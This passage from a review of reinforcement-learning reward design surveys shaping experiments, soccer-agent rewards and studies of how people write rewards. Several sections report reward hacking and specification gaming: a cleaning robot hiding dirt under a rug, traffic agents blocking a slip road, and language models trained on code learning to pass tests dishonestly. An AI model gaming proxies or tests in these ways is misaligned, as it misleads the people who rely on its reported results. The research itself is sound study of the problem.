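On the lava task, shortest-path shaping beat both straight-line shaping and no shaping. Its advantage over no shaping was barely significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). Straight-line shaping did no better than no shaping, and on the wall task with the narrower view it did reliably worse (0.82 against 0.94), even though it left the best policy unchanged.

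The difference seems to come from the opening in the barrier. After about the first 100,000 steps, agents without a bonus failed the lava task mainly by running out of time, and in 88 percent of those failures they hadn't crossed the lava line. A shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while a straight-line potential often rises towards the barrier. With the wider view, trained agents ran out of time without crossing in 23.1 percent of episodes under straight-line shaping and 6.1 percent under shortest-path shaping.

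The better potential also requires the designer to know more. The designer must have a map of every level to compute the shortest path, and so already knows the way to the goal. The agent doesn't need the map after training, so the method can still be useful for training a robot in simulation, but it helps less with a task that nobody knows how to solve.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less of its surroundings, and found no evidence that it does.

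### More deaths in the lava

On the lava task with the wider view, agents without a bonus died in 22.5 percent of episodes during the first 500,000 steps of training, compared with 53.3 percent for agents with straight-line shaping and 28.9 percent for those with shortest-path shaping. With the narrower view, the figures were 18.7, 58.2 and 43.0 percent, in the same order.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the cause, which is the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Their potentials are negative everywhere else, so ending an episode anywhere, including in lava, raises the potential to zero and earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava from there earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

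Dying doesn't earn more bonus in the long run, and only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so the best policy still avoids lava. But an untrained agent estimates its later rewards poorly, and the immediate 0.5 strongly influences what it learns. Straight-line shaping was probably the more dangerous of the two because it also led agents to the edge of the lava more often.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential of the squares next to lava by 0.118, but the agents learned no faster and died in 56.3 percent of early episodes. The terminal rule may explain why. The change reduces the reward for approaching the edge, but it raises the bonus for stepping into the lava from there by the same amount. It also lowers the potential around the opening, which the agent has to use.

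A positive potential would turn the bonus for dying into a penalty. For example, adding 1 to the shortest-path potential makes it 0 at the start and nearly 1 beside the goal, so an agent that stepped into lava would lose whatever potential it had gained. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this change only on the wall task, for a different reason.

### Shaped agents that never learned

On the wall task with the narrower view, three of the ten agents with shortest-path shaping never learned. They went in loops until time ran out in nearly every episode. The other seven did very well, and so did all ten agents without a bonus.

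Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the failures came from the small reward a negative potential gives for every step that continues play. This reward doesn't change how policies rank by discounted return, but it increases the undiscounted sum of rewards over a long episode. In the three failed runs, rewards totaled 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 in those that reached the goal. PPO learns from estimates over short stretches of play, and the program also rescaled the rewards, so the agents might not have been responding to the discounted sums in the theorem.

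To test this, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode. Waiting then brought a small penalty instead of a small reward, and agents that timed out earned less than those that reached the goal. Yet two of ten agents still never learned, and looping was no less common. The shift also makes the final step into the goal less rewarding. On a shortest path of twelve moves, that step loses 0.92 in potential, which nearly cancels the reward of about 0.96 for arriving.

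So the small reward can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations, which they haven't tested. One is that the rewards are rescaled, and the other is that PPO's prediction of future reward has to account for a potential that depends on the agent's position on the full map, which the agent can't see.

Shaping may not have caused the failures. If the bonus made no difference, three failures in one group of ten and none in the other would happen about one time in five. But other experiments have had similar trouble. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, a form of potential-based shaping made one learning method slightly unstable in a different grid world. With another method, the agent learned a policy that was safe but earned no reward.

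### A cleaning robot with sound shaping and the wrong goal

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a task in which the base reward is wrong, unlike in the MiniGrid tasks. A robot works in a 5-by-5 room with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. The proxy score is a sensor's count of the squares, excluding the bin, that don't look dirty. It starts at 20 and can rise to 24. The true score is the number of units delivered to the bin, at most 4.

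Osei first confirmed that the sensor's readings were nearly the same for good and bad behaviour. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered up all the dirt had an average proxy score of 24 and an average true score of 0. An honest hand-written policy had an average proxy score of 23.9 and an average true score of 3.6.

Osei then trained an agent on changes in the sensor's count. Random exploration rarely finds the few squares that matter, so Osei added a potential-based bonus that guided the agent to the nearest dirt or, if it was carrying some, to the bin. The trained agent covered two squares and delivered nothing, with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0. The shaping theorem doesn't help here because the base reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the bin to the rug.

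For a second agent, Osei subtracted 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. This agent also reached a proxy score of 23, but it never used the rug, and it delivered two of the four units.

The penalty fits the task unusually well. A square stops looking dirty only if the robot covers the dirt or picks it up, and any dirt it picks up is either in the bin or still on board when the episode ends. The rise in the proxy score therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. With a penalty of 1 per event, the sensor reward minus the penalties would equal the true score. With a penalty of 2, it equals the true score minus the number of penalised events.

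Osei correctly stresses that the agent never received the true score in training, but the penalty supplied the same information. In effect, Osei replaced the wrong base reward with a right one. This was possible because Osei knew both exploits and the program could detect each one. A designer who can detect every use of the rug could probably also count deliveries.

If the designer limits penalised events to K per episode, for instance by blocking the action once the limit is reached, the same sum guarantees that the true score is at most K below the rise in the proxy score. Osei proved this but didn't test a hard limit.

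The experiment is small, with one fixed layout and a single reported result for each trained agent. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and Osei's fix included 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards the first agent's. So the demonstrations mattered, and the result doesn't show what the penalty would achieve alone.

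Osei's counts also contain some inconsistencies. Osei writes that the second agent no longer abandoned dirt, but lists one penalised event and no rugs, which means the agent finished with dirt still on board. For the first agent, the tally gives a rise of two in the proxy score, but the score rose by three, from 20 to 23.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had earlier studied wrong base rewards more systematically. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulators of motorway traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment for diabetes, and for the Atari game *Riverraid*. The proxies had three types of fault. In misweighting, the proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance. In an ontological fault, the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting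 time. In a scope fault, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

They trained agents on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether larger networks earned less true reward.

| Simulator | Type of fault | Proxy | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
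| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
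| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions, because the agent's behaviour changes in kind at a certain network size. In their traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, for example, only the larger networks had cars block the slip road (on-ramp), a behaviour Laidlaw and colleagues also found in that simulation. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly.

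The COVID agent's reward covered health and the economy, but the true reward also included a political penalty, on the assumption that people resent restrictions when they see little sign of disease. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it incurred the political penalty.

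Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In one traffic simulation, agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In *Riverraid*, longer training under the misweighted proxy eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not. With the penalty for shooting, more capable agents survived longer and earned higher in-game scores, so a faulty proxy didn't always do harm.

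Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even after training, but the agents still exploited the difference between them.

The change was also hard to detect without knowing the true reward. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

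The insulin result depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, counting the cost of both insulin and emergency visits. By that measure the larger networks did worse, although their treatment lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator but made health the true objective and cost part of the proxy.

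### Later evidence on capability and warning signs

Later work has confirmed the basic finding. Laidlaw and colleagues observed reward hacking in several simulators, including the traffic, COVID and insulin ones, and Liu and colleagues still used these three as test cases in 2026. But both studies compared training methods rather than networks of different sizes, so neither tested for the sudden drops.

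The link Pan and colleagues found between capability and reward hacking seems not to hold in every setting. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though every model had one. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

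The difference may lie in which behaviour the proxy rewards most. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test, so a more skilful agent can get a full score without cheating. In the traffic simulation, blocking the slip road earned more reward than merging, so greater skill made the agent better at finding the bad solution. The *SpecBench* gap also includes programs that fail the hidden tests because of ordinary mistakes, which are more common among weaker models.

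Pan and colleagues reported "little prior warning" of the sudden drops, but two studies of language models trained on programming problems suggest that warning is sometimes possible. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the training step at which half of a model's attempts would be hacks. They fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict the typical step for a larger model under eight new training set-ups, with an error of 11.3 percent. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict its other runs gave an error of 23.5 percent.

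Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early signs of hacking within a single training run. At intervals they asked the model whether solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and how a wrong solution might pass. The model became good at answering all three questions about 40 training steps before it began to hack regularly. Some models that rarely hacked but answered well soon began to hack a great deal.

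Both methods depend on exploits that the researchers already knew how to recognise. Deng and colleagues' simulator also needs earlier runs on the same set of problems. It is unclear whether either method would have helped someone training the first traffic agent large enough to discover that it could block the road.

### What small tasks can establish

Small tasks are good for isolating causes. The circling bicycle showed that a one-sided bonus can fail, but nobody retrained the bicycle with only the bonus changed to a potential-based one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar made that comparison on their grids. No successes in 20 runs is also strong evidence by the standards of the field, since a true success rate above about 14 percent would produce this result less than one time in twenty.

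A small task can also disprove a general claim. For example, a single grid on which potential-based shaping reliably slows learning is enough to disprove the claim that such shaping never hurts learning. Success on a small task is harder to generalize. Shortest-path shaping helped on a grid with one barrier and a known map, but that doesn't show that a designer could find an equally good potential for soccer.

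These experiments can't show how often progress rewards or proxies fail in practice, because the researchers chose the tasks and wrote the faulty rewards to study failure. Pan and colleagues' five cases out of nine therefore can't be read as a failure rate, and neither can the entries in Krakovna's catalogue. The exact numbers also depend on the details of each experiment. The 53.3 percent death rate, for instance, was measured with a negative potential, a particular grid and one setting of PPO, and the agents' lack of memory may have made loops more likely.

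Exploits in small worlds also tend to be easy to find. Osei's robot needed only one action to cover dirt, and an agent on a grid can discover a loop by wandering. In a larger task an exploit may take skill, so a weak agent may behave well only because it hasn't found the exploit yet. In the traffic task, the smaller networks merged as the designers wanted, even though they had the same faulty reward as the larger networks that blocked the road.

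## Soccer-playing agents trained with progress rewards

Soccer agents that play well were usually trained with progress rewards. Darwin United was an early example. More recent teams have published reward formulas and weights, so readers can check which rewards a player could collect repeatedly and what stopped it from doing so.

The main argument for progress rewards is that agents often learn much less without them. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) trained simulated players alone with a ball, then one against one, then two against two. Players who were also rewarded for reaching the ball and moving it upfield succeeded much more often than those rewarded only for the result. The final teams learned to pass in under 40 million steps, compared with at least 40 billion for an earlier project in the same simulator. The progress rewards probably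 explain only part of the difference, because Samtani and colleagues also trained the players in stages and let new players learn from their opponents' experience.

Other successful projects used progress rewards. *Diversity is Strength* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that won both the five-a-side and eleven-a-side tracks of a 2022 football AI competition. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained teams of two and five that learned to beat hand-written opponents. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a humanoid 51 centimetres tall in simulation and then put it on a real pitch. Starting face down, with ten seconds to get up and shoot, it scored in 29 of 50 attempts.

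### The checkpoint reward

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free simulator of full eleven-a-side matches with two rewards. The plain one gives 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding. The other, called the checkpoint reward, adds a bonus for bringing the ball closer to the opponents' goal. It divides the opponents' half into ten zones by distance from the goal, and the team earns 0.1 the first time in each episode that it has the ball in a given zone. Going back and forth between zones therefore earns nothing more.

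A team that scores from long range also receives the bonuses for any zones it skipped. Otherwise the bonus would favour a slow dribble over a long shot, as the bonus for touches did. In the earlier example, the long kick scores at step 18 and the dribble at step 20, with γ at 0.99. If the dribble enters a new zone every second step and the kick skips them all, the dribble is worth 1.71, while the kick is worth 0.83 without the bonuses for skipped zones and 1.67 with them. The dribble is still worth slightly more because it collects some of its bonuses earlier. Without discounting, the two would be worth the same.

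The checkpoint reward isn't potential-based, because a team that never scores keeps whatever it has collected. Without discounting, a team that reaches all ten zones and loses 1–0 gets a total reward of 0, the same as a team that never leaves its own half and draws 0–0. But once a team has scored, its checkpoint reward for the match is always 1, so only further goals can raise its total.

Kurach and colleagues trained agents using three learning methods with each reward, did five runs per setting, and judged the agents by goal difference. Against the hardest of the simulator's built-in opponents, agents needed the checkpoint reward and 500 million training steps to score more goals than they conceded. Against the medium opponent, agents trained on the plain reward also scored slightly more than they conceded with two of the methods. The checkpoint reward greatly sped up learning for the two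 methods that adjust a policy directly, but the third, which learns the values of actions, did about equally well with either reward.

Researchers still use the checkpoint reward. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a single attack of at most 200 steps, which ends when the player scores or loses the ball. A player can earn at most 2.0. One that takes the ball through all ten zones and then loses it earns 1.0, so a failed attack can earn half the maximum. The checkpoint reward has more influence here than in a full match, where a team can score several goals but collect the reward for each zone only once.

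### Which rewards can a player repeat?

The table compares the main progress rewards with the reward for a goal. The last column shows whether a player could increase its total reward by repeating the same actions.

| Project | Progress reward | Goal | Profit from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurach and colleagues | 0.1 for first having the ball in each of ten zones | 1 | None |
| Samtani and colleagues | About a tenth of a goal for first reaching the ball, then rewards for changes in distance | A tenth of the maximum number of steps | None, because every step has a cost |
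| Bettini and colleagues | 10 times the fall in the ball's distance to the goal | 100 | Almost none, because moving the ball back costs as much |
| Bettini and colleagues | 0.1 times the fall in the nearest player's distance to the ball | 100 | Some, until opponents start to play |
| Sun and colleagues (2023) | 0.2 for winning the ball, −0.2 for losing it | 1, plus 2 for winning the match | Almost none |
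| Sun and colleagues (2023) | 0.0003 for holding the ball, for some agents only | 1, plus 2 for winning the match | Some, but less than a goal per match |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | 0.1 times forward speed and 0.05 times speed towards the ball | 1,000 | Some, but less than 1 percent of a goal |

Samtani and colleagues came closest to rewarding the behaviour in the soccer story, since their player earns a substantial bonus for reaching the ball, though only once per match. In a match of at most 600 steps, a goal earns 60 and first reaching the ball earns about 6. After that, the player earns small rewards for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and loses the same amounts for moving it back. It also loses 0.1 at every step, so a player that goes round in circles steadily loses reward.

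A penalty for each step can create a different problem by giving a struggling player a reason to end the match quickly. Here, the weights ensure that a player can't gain by letting the other side score. The step penalties total 60 if all 600 steps run out, while conceding a goal carries a penalty of 60 on top of the penalties for the steps already played.

Bettini and colleagues used their bonus for approaching the ball only at the start of training, before the opponents began to play. To avoid penalising players for kicking the ball away, the bonus ignored changes in distance while the ball was moving. This created a small reward cycle, because a player could kick the ball away without penalty and earn the bonus again for walking after it. But the player would have to close a distance of 1,000 units to earn as much as it would from a goal, and matches lasted at most 50 seconds.

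The bonus for holding the ball in Sun and colleagues' competition project has no such cut-off. An agent that earned it on every step of a standard 3,000-step match would collect 0.9, slightly less than the reward for one goal. The penalty for losing the ball is 0.2 and the reward for winning it back is also 0.2, but a successful slide tackle earns another 0.1. An agent trained with all three could therefore gain reward by giving the ball away and tackling to recover it, and doing so ten times would add as much as a goal. This would be risky against a strong opponent, and the main competition agent trained without the tackle bonus. Sun and colleagues kept that agent's reward list short because they thought relying too much on hand-made rewards would narrow its play.

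Haarnoja and colleagues' reward for forward speed is the easiest to collect repeatedly, because it doesn't depend on where the player goes. A robot that ran in circles would earn it forever, much like the bicycle. But the reward is small. The robot walked at 0.57 metres per second, so the two speed rewards together could give it at most 0.0855 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, earning that much at every step forever is worth 8.55, while a goal is worth 1,000.

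These small rewards can still help because the robot acts 40 times a second, so discounting quickly reduces the value of a distant goal. A goal 12 seconds away is worth about as much as an endless stream of speed rewards, and a goal 30 seconds away is worth almost nothing. The robot therefore learns mostly from the small rewards when it is far from scoring, but when it is close, shooting is worth more.

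### Taking rewards away from the humanoid

Haarnoja and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each of the speed rewards on two agents. The first was a soccer skill, trained to score against an opponent that fell over immediately and stayed down. The second was the full one-against-one agent, which began with the help of that skill and played against earlier copies of itself.

| Reward removed | Soccer skill | Full agent |
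|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Didn't learn | Learned less well |
| Speed towards the ball | Learned later, ended slightly better | Ended slightly worse |

The agent needed the forward-speed reward to learn the soccer skill, even though that reward has nothing to do with the ball. An untrained agent first has to discover that it can walk, and without this reward it apparently never did. Reducing the reward's weight instead of removing it slowed learning at first but led to a slightly better result.

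The results for the ball reward are harder to explain. The reward might have slightly distorted the soccer skill by making the robot hurry to the ball when a slower approach would have set up a better shot. Hurrying is more useful when an opponent is also going for the ball, which could be why the full agent benefited. Haarnoja and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and both differences were small. At least in this project, the same progress reward could help or slightly hurt depending on the opponent.

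### Rolling, standing still and broken knees

The humanoid project also produced several unwanted behaviours. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with rewards only for goals scored and conceded, it never learned to get up. Instead, it rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg.

The researchers then tried their full set of rewards, including a penalty for being on the ground. These agents got up and stood still but never learned to walk or score, even though they would have earned rewards for moving forward and towards the ball. The reward weights may explain why. Each second on the ground brought a penalty of 20, while a second of good walking earned at most 3.4 from the two speed rewards. A one-second fall therefore cancelled the rewards from almost six seconds of walking, and agents fall often when they start learning. They had no reward cycle to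 exploit, but standing still carried less risk of a penalty than practising walking.

The researchers solved this by training two skills separately, getting up and scoring. In the final stage, they pushed the full agent to imitate whichever skill suited its situation. This pressure faded as the agent's expected return rose and disappeared above a set threshold, so the agent could improve on both skills. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, had used a similar approach for simulated two-a-side matches. Their players first imitated human movements, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played full matches, in which both team-mates earned a reward when their side scored.

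The real robot had two further problems. Powerful strides and kicks broke gears in its knees, and leaning forward, which made it faster in simulation, made it fall over on the pitch. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty for high forces on the knees and a reward for staying upright. The original rewards left out damage to the robot, and the simulator didn't show how easily a leaning robot would fall, so neither problem came from a progress bonus. Of the eight terms in the final reward, only the two for speed were there to help the agent explore. Most of the others described the task more fully or protected the robot.

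### Subtler effects on play

Progress rewards can affect how a team plays even when it scores goals. Bettini and colleagues found that when all the players on a team used the same policy, they crowded around the ball, as young children do. This left nobody to pass to and nobody to defend if the opponents won the ball. The researchers attributed the crowding to the reward, because players earned it mainly by moving the ball.

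Bettini and colleagues also trained teams with the same rewards but with a method that forced the players to behave differently from one another. These teams learned to pass, and in five-a-side one player became a goalkeeper. When the best team of each kind met in 10,000 matches, the varied team won 50.6 percent of them and had more of the ball. So the crowding came from the reward and the shared policy together, and the researchers could fix it without changing the reward.

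Sun and colleagues used a progress reward to change a team's style on purpose. They wanted varied practice opponents for their main agent, so they gave one opponent a bonus for holding the ball. Over 100 games against the same opponent, the agent trained with this bonus kept the ball longer than the other agents they compared and was the least likely to pass, while the main agent scored the most goals. The effect was useful here, but a designer who added the same bonus only to speed up learning might get a team that holds the ball too much.

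The group later made such rewards adjustable. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025), Sun, Shen and colleagues trained a single five-a-side policy with settings for ten preferences, including scoring, passing, holding the ball and keeping a certain distance between players. They raised four of the preferences from 0 to 1 in small steps, playing 1,000 games at each setting, and the matching behaviour changed smoothly. When instructed to attack all-out, the team scored more goals than when instructed to play a balanced game, but it also conceded more and won less often.

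### What the working designs share

In all these projects, a goal is worth much more than a player can easily gain by repeating a progress reward. Some progress rewards are available only once, some turn negative when the player loses the progress it made, and some are so small that even an endless supply is worth less than a goal. Several projects also reduced the need for progress rewards by starting with easier tasks or weaker opponents. The researchers judged their agents by goals, wins or success rates, so they would have noticed a team that collected progress rewards without scoring.

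The rewards for changes in distance resemble potential-based shaping but omit the discount factor, and Haarnoja and colleagues' speed rewards don't have that form. The designers didn't need the strict guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. They knew roughly how fast their players could move and how long matches would last, so they could choose weights that left a wide margin.

These projects can't show how often such designs work, because researchers rarely publish rewards that failed. Haarnoja and colleagues searched extensively for their reward weights, and they report the set they chose and a few variations. Other faults are mentioned only in passing. Kurach and colleagues, for instance, removed an option to switch players in defence because agents misused it to hand control back to the simulator's built-in program.

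The capped bonuses and large goal rewards these teams shared may not explain their success. The projects also had capable learning methods, staged training and a great deal of computing time, and unpublished failures may have used the same kinds of rewards. A direct test would retrain one of these teams with a bonus for every touch of the ball, keeping everything else the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar made that kind of comparison on small grids, but none of these soccer projects reports one.

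## Studies of how people and language models write rewards

Unlike the designers of those soccer agents, many designers seem never to work out how much reward an agent could get by collecting the same bonus repeatedly. Even people trained in reinforcement learning tend to assign each situation a reward based on how good it looks, then adjust the rewards until the agent behaves as they want.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

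For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people write rewards for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities, and 17 of them were PhD students. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

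Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and scores a point for each one on which it isn't hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. A good agent therefore goes back and forth between the water and the food.

Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward was easy to find, because they could use the score itself, which was 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants added some kind of shaping.

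Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53 percent of the experts had written a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. A better learning algorithm wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the reward.

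One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. Being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, and being fed but thirsty earned −0.35. If the food is nine steps from the water, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns, by rough arithmetic, about 0.18 per step, allowing for moments of thirst. Even a lucky trip, on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, averages only about 0.13 per step, because the agent walks all the way back hungry and thirsty. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and drink forever, much as the soccer player's best policy was to keep tapping the ball.

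Most participants (83 percent) graded situations in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One of them warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. That participant still submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed in this way when the food was far away.

The study covers one game and one hour of work, mostly by students, and a professional with more time might catch such errors. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, far fewer than someone designing a soccer reward would.

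### Praise as a signal

People who teach by reward and punishment make a similar mistake, and experiments suggest why. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people recruited online to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to cross a three-by-three grid from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The path went two tiles up and two tiles right, around four tiles of garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

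A dog can treat praise as a signal that a move was right or as a reward to collect. The difference matters when the dog can walk in a loop. Suppose a teacher gives 1 for each right move and −1 for each wrong one. The dog goes up two tiles, right one, down two through the garden, and left to where it started. Four of those moves are right, including the one that leaves the garden, and two are wrong. If the dog adds up its rewards, it gains 2 on every lap and has no reason to enter the house, though it could work out the route if it treated the same responses as signals.

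Of the 39 teachers, 36 created at least one such reward cycle. Ho and colleagues asked the teachers which mixtures of praise and scolding a dog would find worthwhile, so they didn't have to assume how much praise makes up for a scolding. The six-step loop earned 1.20 on average. In a follow-up, half the teachers had a scale of physical rewards and punishments and half had a scale of spoken ones. The results were almost the same (36 of 40 and 35 of 40).

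In three more experiments with 180 people each, Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers would remove a reward cycle once a dog began to exploit it. The learners in these experiments changed their behaviour in response to feedback. Some treated feedback as a signal, and people taught them the whole task. Others added it up as a standard reinforcement learner does. People taught them to stay on the path, but these learners often kept walking there to collect praise and never went into the house. Teachers didn't cut their praise for these learners any more than for the others. In general, the better a learner was at maximising reward, the less success people had in training it.

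The task could be taught, because simulated teachers trained every kind of learner by rewarding them only when they reached the house by the path and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

Unlike a fixed reward function, human teachers give less praise as a learner improves. In another experiment, a dog improved regardless of what its teacher did and then completed the task perfectly for seven days in a row. By then teachers were praising right moves less, and the six-step loop earned only 0.19, too little to distinguish from zero. This is closer to Skinner's way of training animals, although teachers still responded to a right move with about 0.43 on average.

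Ho's experiments don't prove why Booth's experts went wrong, because Ho's teachers were responding to single moves, not writing a formula, and they may have assumed that a dog or a child would want to go home eventually. But the same habit would explain both results. A designer who writes 0.3 for "hungry but not thirsty" may mean "this is fairly good", whereas the learner receives 0.3 at every step it spends in that state. Inverse reward design treats such numbers as evidence of what the designer meant.

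### Tuning a reward to one learner

Designers test a reward by training an agent and watching what it does, then change the reward and try again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Trial and error catches obvious failures but may also produce a reward that works with only one learning algorithm or one group of settings.

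Booth and colleagues wrote 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, trained ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward kept agents fed at least four times as long at 0.8 than at 0.99.

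They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts wrote. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain reward for not being hungry.

Twenty-two of the experts had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of them, or 68 percent, had overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. One expert had tried a reward that, with one standard algorithm, kept the agent fed for 138,092 of a possible million steps in training. With the same algorithm, the reward this expert submitted kept the agent fed for 1,031 steps.

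The test for overfitting was fairly easy to meet. An expert counted as having overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, any reward they had rejected beat their final choice by a margin of four fed steps per 200-step episode. An expert who had correctly picked the best reward for their own algorithm could therefore still count as having overfitted. This matters little to a designer who will never change the algorithm, but if a researcher uses the same reward to compare algorithms, it may favour the one it was tuned on.

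### Published rewards for self-driving cars

The same habits appear in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents, most of them from leading conferences and journals. It examined ten in detail, usually with help from those papers' authors, and developed eight checks for a reward function.

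| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 of these examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank behaviour as people would? | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
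| Does it leave out something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the task in full? | 1 of 10 did |

To check the ranking, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. But suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, and the parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues had enough information to make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of them the car that crashes earned more.

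The comparison left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would usually favour the crash even more, because the reward for progress comes before the penalty.

Even a reward that passes this test may accept far too many crashes. Suppose a parked car earns 0, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −90. Driving then breaks even at nine successful trips per crash. If each trip is one kilometre, that is a crash every 9.5 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. No reward required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

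A realistic penalty for crashing can stop an inexperienced agent from ever learning to drive, much as the humanoid soccer robot learned to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept this, but point out that a penalty mild enough for a beginner becomes too mild as the agent improves. They suggest putting the realistic penalty in the base reward and treating any leniency as temporary shaping, which the designer phases out during training.

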